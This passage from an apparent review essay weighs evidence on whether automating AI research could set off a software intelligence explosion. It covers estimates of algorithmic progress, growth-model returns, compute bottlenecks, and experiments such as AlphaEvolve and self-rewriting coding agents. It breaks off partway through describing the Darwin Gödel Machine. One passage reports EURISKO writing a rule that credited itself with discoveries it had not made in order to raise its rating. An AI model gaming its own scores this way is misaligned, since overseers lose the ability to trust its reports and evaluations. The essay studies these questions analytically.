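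Anson Ho, the lead researcher, has since described the weaknesses of such estimates, including his own, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Companies often keep their computing budgets secret, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computing power for training. Taken literally, that one comparison implies a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, per year.

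The statistical formula avoids such absurd results but assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, pointed out that this is false and could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also distorts the estimates. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its larger model's ability and took 3 per cent as much computing to train. Researchers who count only the small model's training record a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that gain depends on having trained the large model first.

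Ho's current guess for the whole training process is a tenfold gain every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This is higher than his pretraining estimate partly because it includes post-training, when developers later teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models performed as well as models with about ten times as much pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, but those measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

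### A few changes that need large computers

A tenfold gain every year would mean a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with broadly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to find out where such gains come from. They compared how much computing each version needed to predict text equally well.

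Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. The individual gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes improved only 7.9-fold. The researchers then added published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, but could still account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models, far short of 22,000-fold.

They found most of the rest by training models of different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can refer back to earlier words directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a gap of about 350-fold, not counting later refinements of the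 transformer.

The other change that helps more at large scale was a new rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. OpenAI researchers had recommended spending most of any increase on model size, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that size and data should grow together. At 2023 budgets, the new rule gave a further 3.7-fold gain. All the remaining changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain, bringing the total to 3,360-fold, or roughly twelve doublings. The two changes that help more at large scale produced more than ten of those doublings.

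Some of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from a few old ideas whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

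This is a serious problem for predictions of a software-only explosion, since an AI on fixed hardware couldn't get gains that depend on ever larger training runs. But the evidence is limited. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models, and the researchers extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of computing. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, which better data would explain more easily.

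### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge argued, in a post discussed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) is the most direct test of this claim so far. Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

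At the largest computing budget tested, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold. The newest model trained on the newest data gained only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found in their experiments that the combined gain was much smaller than the separate gains suggest.

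Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over fully to the largest models. Careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Much research on model design also went into making large training runs possible, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. They also didn't test text written by other models or by paid experts.

Their result could support either side of the debate. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering cannot keep improving a fixed archive forever. But as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them, automated researchers could test many data improvements by training small models and comparing the scores.

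### The GPT-2 record

Training a new model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has become an informal benchmark. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute the fall to algorithmic progress. But training time is a fair measure of algorithmic progress only if the hardware stays the same, and today's chips are much faster than those OpenAI had in 2019.

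The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures improvements in training on fixed hardware. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a model that predicts text as well as the smallest version of GPT-2. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by the middle of 2025, a speedup of more than fifteenfold. It came from many changes to the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the code that runs on the chips. The contest is strong evidence that a well-studied training procedure can still be very inefficient. It is weaker evidence about leading models, because entrants can tune everything to one small model and one target score.

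The table compares the main estimates, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill and two colleagues, both of which Ho lists in his essay.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| GPT-2 training time | One fixed target, 2019–2026 | About 2.5-fold |
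| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | About 3-fold |
| Ho's 2026 guess | All training | 10-fold |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold |

The controlled experiments give lower figures than most of the estimates from published models. The experiments use small models and leave out post-training, so they probably understate progress at the leading companies. The higher estimates rely on uncertain computing budgets and may include gains from distillation. An improvement of several-fold a year is plausible for the whole process, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it is 3-fold or 10-fold. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than twice the rate of improvement Sherry and Thompson found for the median problem at a problem size of a billion.

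### Which layers have ceilings

Only some of the layers of software in an AI system have a known limit. Sorting by comparison has a proven limit, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the use of a chip's capacity has an obvious practical one. If a program already runs a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, rewriting it can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Developers can also speed up arithmetic by using fewer bits for each number, but after going from 16 bits to 4 they can halve the number of bits only twice more.

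A new architecture can avoid such limits because it changes how many calculations are necessary. The transformer outperformed the LSTM by learning more from each multiplication, not by multiplying numbers in fewer steps, and nobody has proved a useful limit on how much a model can learn from each one. The score itself has a limit, since no model can predict every next word, but that limit doesn't determine how much computing a model needs to get close to it. People can become experts from far less text than GPT-4 needed, which suggests that algorithms could still become much better at learning from data.

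| Layer | Known ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by comparison | Proven minimum number of comparisons | At most 2.5 per cent for a million items |
| Arithmetic with short numbers | One bit per number | Two more halvings from 4 bits |
| Chip utilisation | The chip's maximum speed | Twofold at 50 per cent utilisation |
| Filtering existing text | A finite stock of text | Unknown |
| Architecture | None known | Unknown |
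| Learning from data | None known | Probably large, judging by people |
| Training method | None known | Unknown |

A layer that can't be improved much can still limit the whole system if it uses much of the computing, just as slow steps limit research in Thorstad's argument. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing and AI can improve only one of them, the whole system can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Sorting takes up too little of AI training to have this effect. Large training runs and experiments take up much more, and according to Gundlach and colleagues, the biggest past improvements in architecture gave their full benefit only when companies also bought more computing.

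## Economic models of the feedback loop

AI companies made their algorithms several times more efficient each year while rapidly hiring researchers and buying chips. To predict what would happen if AI took over the research, we need to know how much extra effort each further gain took. Economists have a standard equation for this, which replaces Yudkowsky's *k* and Bostrom's recalcitrance with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

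### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the general form of the equation in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort produces only about 1.5 times as much progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

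The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *R*^λ/*A*^β. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that rate falls by about 30 per cent each time efficiency doubles.

Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. The growth rate stays constant when these effects cancel out, which happens when efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. This ratio is the return to research, *r*. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, *r* is 2, and a field that doubles its research effort every two years doubles its efficiency every year.

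Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. The simplest assumption is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate becomes *A*^λ/*A*^β, or *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, *A* keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.

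Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the condition with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns therefore can't rule out an acceleration unless it also shows that each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

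### Why the equation reaches infinity

When AI does the research, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, β is 1/*r* and the factor is 2^(1/*r* − 1), which is about 0.89 for *r* = 1.2 and about 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 30 days.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for an endless series |
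|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 1,600 days | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 300 days | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 188 days | 275 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 80 days | 81 days |

The last column uses the formula for the sum of a shrinking geometric series. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the one before, so the total time is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 0.891, or about 9.2 times the first doubling time. In theory, the AI therefore doubles its efficiency infinitely many times in about nine months.

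No real system could do this. By the 61st doubling, the AI would have only 42 minutes to find, test and install an improvement as large as all the previous ones combined. Its algorithms would already be about a billion billion times as efficient as at the start, so a training run that originally needed 10^27 operations would need only about a billion, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The equation must stop applying well before then, because *r* has to fall as improvements run out. It can still describe the early doublings, and even ten of them would be a thousandfold gain.

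An *r* below 1 wouldn't necessarily mean slow progress either. With an *r* of 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a recent year of progress from software and hardware combined, but the progress would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

### How researchers estimate *r*

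If progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates, most from Epoch AI.

| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
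| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. Their estimate for algorithms in general is the least reliable. They divided the 28 per cent annual improvement that Sherry and Thompson found for the median problem at very large sizes by the 7 per cent growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. That growth is a poor measure of research effort because most programmers don't invent algorithms.

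Satisfiability solvers have one of the highest values in the table, although satisfiability is NP-complete. Research can therefore yield high returns even on a problem that is intractable in the worst case. Chess has the only value below 1, which fits Felten's view that returns in chess are poor.

For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson raise the estimate to between 1 and 4, because research also makes models more capable and improves them after pretraining. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and an AI on fixed hardware would not. Davidson and Houlden (2025) show each adjustment separately in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

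| Consideration | Estimate of *r* after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training computer vision models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces abler models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

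The final value depends heavily on judgement. For example, the second row multiplies *r* by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and keeping the other steps the same gives an *r* of almost exactly 1, while using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving *r* a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That estimate follows from the range, since 58 per cent of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use. It reasonably summarises their uncertainty but isn't independent evidence for an explosion.

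In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) reach a similar conclusion from separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below it. They also warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. Better statistics would not fully solve this, because all the data come from years when people did the research and computing power was growing.

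### The loop as a product of elasticities

The calculation so far assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do. A more efficient algorithm could instead produce a more capable model, and nobody knows how much more research that model would do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into links and measure each by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

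The strength of the whole loop is the product of three numbers:

- the return to research, *r*
- the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI ability
- the elasticity of AI ability with respect to algorithmic efficiency

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Suppose instead that *r* is 2, a 1 per cent rise in ability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 0.8 per cent to ability. The product is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.8 per cent, and the effect dies away. Because the three numbers are multiplied, one low number can keep the product below 1 even when the other two are high.

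Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set *r* to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have roughly tripled every year. They also find that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

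With these values, the loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or about 15 per cent more research productivity per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, differ by one point.

The estimate of the actual effect starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about half, so the loop has a strength of only about 0.56.

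The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the survey was about a different Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the engineers do, because experiments still need computing power. But the average could hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, it would have averaged about 15 per cent a point, just enough to reach the threshold.

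The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows what happens if we change only that rate and keep research inputs growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues' result for the largest models, as Cunningham and colleagues cite it) | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
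| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 guess) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If Ho's guess is right, 9 per cent a point is already more than enough. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop is still below the threshold. In METR's accompanying note, two of the paper's researchers call their figures "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

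### Ceilings and growth spurts

In a growth model, the near-optimal objection is a claim about how soon *r* falls below 1. Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling on software efficiency and lower *r* by the same amount each time efficiency doubles, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling were a tenfold improvement away, *r* would fall from 1.2 to about 0.84 after one doubling, and the acceleration would already have ended.

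They put the ceiling much higher, between a millionfold and 10^16-fold. They estimate that a person uses about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning, while training the first AI able to automate AI research might take around 10^28. The gap is about 10,000-fold, which they widen to a range of 100-fold to a millionfold. They then multiply this range by 10,000 to 10^10 to account for ways an AI could learn more efficiently than people do, such as studying for the equivalent of thousands of years or reading only material relevant to its job.

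The gap between AI and human learning is a good reason to doubt that software is near a ceiling. Estimates of gains beyond human learning are mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Some of the sources of improvement they list may also overlap, and their estimated total is far larger than any recorded improvement in training efficiency.

Even a distant ceiling limits acceleration in their simulation. With every value at its median, the ceiling is 44 doublings away, and *r* drops below 1 after about eight. They also expect only modest benefits from adding researchers, because people and AIs duplicate work and experiments need chips. As a result, progress at the end of those eight doublings is only about a sixth faster than at the start. Most of the speed comes from an assumed initial jump, when full automation makes software progress eight times as fast.

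Across the full range of values, the simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that three or more years of AI progress would happen within one year. The chance of ten years' progress in one year is about 20 per cent. Both figures measure progress in years at the recent rate, from software and computing power combined, and assume that AI has already automated all AI research. Davidson and Houlden expect a result between those predicted by the sceptics and by Yudkowsky, who thought an explosion might take anything from seconds to years.

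A single ceiling is a simplification, because some components of an AI system, such as code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, have much less room to improve than others. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how this leads to growth spurts. If a system has two necessary components whose computing costs add up, then:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two components. If both start at 2, then 1/*A* is ½ + ½, so the overall efficiency *A* is 1. The table shows what happens when AI improves only the second component.

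| Improvement in *A*₂ | Overall efficiency | Share of computing that the second component still uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 25 per cent |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 9 per cent |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 1 per cent |

The overall efficiency can never exceed 2, however good the second component becomes. The share in the last column also determines how strongly each further improvement feeds back into the loop. Suppose the loop would have a strength of 4 if the second component used all the computing. At the start it uses half, so the strength is 2 and improvements come faster and faster. After a threefold improvement it uses a quarter, the strength falls to 1, and the component's own improvement stops accelerating. The system as a whole stops accelerating even earlier. A company that saw only the start of this acceleration could easily mistake it for an intelligence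 explosion.

By the same formula, a proven limit on a small component such as sorting matters little. If sorting takes up a thousandth of an AI's computing, improving everything else still allows a gain of up to a thousandfold.

A spurt could also be limited to certain abilities. AI learns most easily from tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This would be self-sustaining by their definition but not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because he meant machines that surpass people at everything.

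### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI research also needs chips to test ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products. If AI supplies huge numbers of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

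How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Researchers can partly replace computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The table shows how much total research effort rises if AI multiplies a company's research labour by 900, the figure Davidson and Houlden use, while its computing power stays fixed. It uses a standard model that initially gives labour and computing equal weight.

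| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in research effort from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 240-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |

In the last row, research effort follows the same kind of formula as the two-component system, so it can at most double. There is always such a limit when the elasticity is below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and, after a deduction for duplicated work, calculate a 15-fold speed-up in software progress. They settle on a more cautious median of eightfold.

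Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of staff and computing power shifted as relative prices changed. In their basic model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

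Their other model takes into account that a useful experiment may have to be about as large as the leading models of its time. Those models have grown so much that a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to run more of these experiments than before. In this version, labour and computing power are complements, and a shortage of chips would hold back the whole loop. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The study covers only four companies, so it can't settle which version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, including both people who wrote the study, call its findings inconclusive.

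Eth and Davidson give several reasons to expect that AI could work around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI could find errors before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear. It could also focus on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as better prompts and software tools for existing models.

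These are plausible ways to use chips better, but most have a limit. Once researchers have eliminated bugs and wasted runs, for instance, they can't save any more computing that way. Reducing the computing each experiment needs is more promising, because the savings grow as algorithms improve. But those savings would keep the feedback loop going only if useful experiments didn't also have to get larger.

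Some interviews suggest that computing power is a fairly mild bottleneck. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, thought they would work about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If they are right, and the same rule holds for much larger cuts, computing power matters less than labour. But they were imagining a familiar team with fewer chips, and nobody has experience of a team with 900 times as much labour.

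Computing power may also be necessary for the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past improvements gave larger gains in larger runs. In an extreme version, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in an appendix, ability stops rising once algorithms outgrow the available computing power. They point out that the historical pattern may have arisen simply because companies expected to have more chips every year and so looked for algorithms that worked well on large machines. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

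In practice, the supply of chips wouldn't stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this route to their model and show that it can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so on its own. This route is much slower because it requires building chip factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition can delay construction further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

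### Training time, delays and losses

A company also has to train each new model before the model can help with research. Pretraining a leading model can take several months, which limits how many generations fit into a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, the probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. They assumed, however, that training time can keep shrinking as research speeds up. Their result would give less support to the idea of an explosion if safety tests, or tasks that take a long time to practise, set a minimum length for each cycle.

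In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how much delays matter. He uses a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, to measure how much further improvement a small gain in research ability produces. If the number is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. When research is very fast, the length of the cycle limits how fast gains can grow, and a small extra gain can grow by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2, it can grow by at most 44 per cent a year if the cycle takes six months, but almost ninefold if it takes one month. Delays can therefore determine whether an acceleration takes years or looks like FOOM, but not whether it happens.

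Friction in the development process can also reduce the gains as AI models become central to building their successors. For example, an AI might write thousands of promising changes to the training code when the staff have time to check only a few hundred. Lambert calls this weaker process "lossy self-improvement" and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential.

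Burtsev's model includes such losses. His reproduction number is χ*a*/σ, where *a* is the potential boost to research from a more capable AI, σ is the rate at which progress gets harder, and χ is the share of the boost that survives testing, training and deployment. If *a*/σ is 1.5 and 80 per cent of the boost survives, the number is 1.2 and gains build on each other. If only 60 per cent survives, the number is 0.9 and gains fade, so Lambert's friction would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. But the share could rise as AI gets better at checking its own work, so gains that would fade today might build on each other in a few years.

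Companies also learn from one another, which can make the loop stronger across an industry than inside any one firm. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further units at the same company and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company could keep accelerating alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but together they produce 1.1 further units for each unit gained, so the industry could keep accelerating. This would be closer to the shared growth that Hanson expected than to one project pulling far ahead of the others.

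## Experiments in which AI systems improve algorithms and AI software

The growth models use a number for each step of the loop, and most of those numbers come from years when people did all the research. Researchers can also test a step directly by giving an AI system an algorithm, a training program or its own code and measuring how much the system improves it. These tests cover single steps rather than the whole loop.

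### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a program that stalled, was an early attempt at self-improvement. It stored its rules of thumb in the same form as its other knowledge, so a rule could rewrite other rules or itself. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. After simulating many battles, EURISKO produced a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships, and Lenat won. He won again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. He gave the program about 40 per cent of the credit and himself the rest, since he had regularly thrown out its bad ideas.

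EURISKO had less success in improving its own rules. One rule that it wrote looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating although it had contributed nothing. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why such programs stop making discoveries. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had found interesting mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code, which often expressed mathematical ideas in the programming language he used, but a small change to a rule of thumb usually turns it into nonsense. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge, and he spent the following decades building a store of it in a project called Cyc.

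### Faster sorting routines

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an AI system that slightly improved sorting, the standard example of an algorithm with little room for improvement. AlphaDev builds a program one machine instruction at a time, treating each instruction as a move in a game, and learns by trial and error which moves produce correct, fast programs. In one routine for three numbers, A, B and C, B was already guaranteed to be no larger than C. The smallest of the three therefore had to be the smaller of A and B, which let AlphaDev use one fewer instruction.

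According to Google DeepMind (2023), the new routines made a widely used sorting library up to 70 per cent faster for short lists, but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The library sorts a long list by repeatedly splitting it, and it uses the new routines only on the smallest pieces.

AlphaDev's results roughly fit the objection that existing algorithms are already near-optimal. Sorting three numbers still takes three comparisons in the worst case, so AlphaDev could speed up sorting only by a constant factor, and it saved very little on long lists. But it did find instructions to remove from routines that programmers had been tuning for decades.

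### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, has a better source of changes than EURISKO had, because language models suggest them. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a user supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. It runs and scores the edited program, adds it to the database and repeats the process. Most edits fail, but the evaluator detects the failures, so a model's mistakes waste only computing time.

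The table lists some of the results.

| Target | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |
| Multiplying two 3 × 3 grids | 23 multiplications | 23 multiplications |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | Rule designed by experts | 23 per cent faster on average |
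| Attention code for running a transformer | Highly optimised compiler output | 32 per cent faster |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Rule in use at the time | Recovers 0.7 per cent of computing capacity |

The first result improved on Strassen's 1969 method, which uses seven multiplications for a 2 × 2 grid and, applied twice, 49 for a 4 × 4 grid. The new method uses one fewer for the 4 × 4 grid, a saving of about 2 per cent. Larger grids can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 arrangements of blocks, so the saving compounds at each level. A grid with 16,384 rows has seven levels, and the new method needs about 13 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

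AlphaEvolve therefore lowered Strassen's exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792, though theoretical methods for matrix multiplication that nobody can use in practice had already reached 2.3713. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the method had no advantage for AI training, which uses real numbers. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that avoids complex numbers.

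The gains in Google's own software matter more for self-improvement. A chip multiplies large matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends on details of the chip and the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing the tile size, which made the multiplication code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the code had taken only about 5 per cent of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

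The saving in Gemini's training time was a real case of a model speeding up the training of its successors, but the effect was tiny. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to a model's capability score. At that rate, it would take about fifteen savings of this size to gain one point. It may matter more that AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken engineers months. A company that can repeat this across hundreds of components might collect many small savings. Novikov and colleagues report only one such saving in Gemini's training time, so we can't tell how quickly later savings would shrink.

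The results on mathematics also give the sceptic some support. On a set of more than 50 open problems, most of them about finding an object with some extreme property, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Its creators think that many of the answers it only matched were already optimal. Many of its improvements were very small, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions a later project in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to strengthen proofs that some problems are hard to solve even approximately, so AI can help to prove limits on algorithms as well as to find better ones.

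AlphaEvolve found worse matrix multiplication methods when it used a single small model instead of its usual mix of models, so better models do invent better algorithms. But AlphaEvolve also depends on people to define what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their problems before the system produced valid solutions, because they discovered hidden requirements only once the search had begun.

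The method has spread quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available models, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. This fits Hanson's expectation that information would leak between competitors and keep any one competitor's lead small.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that other systems use, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

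Their system consists of coding agents. An agent is a language model together with ordinary code that gives it instructions and tools, such as a way to view and edit files. One round works like this:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and those with few descendants so far.
2. The agent reads records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
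3. The agent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
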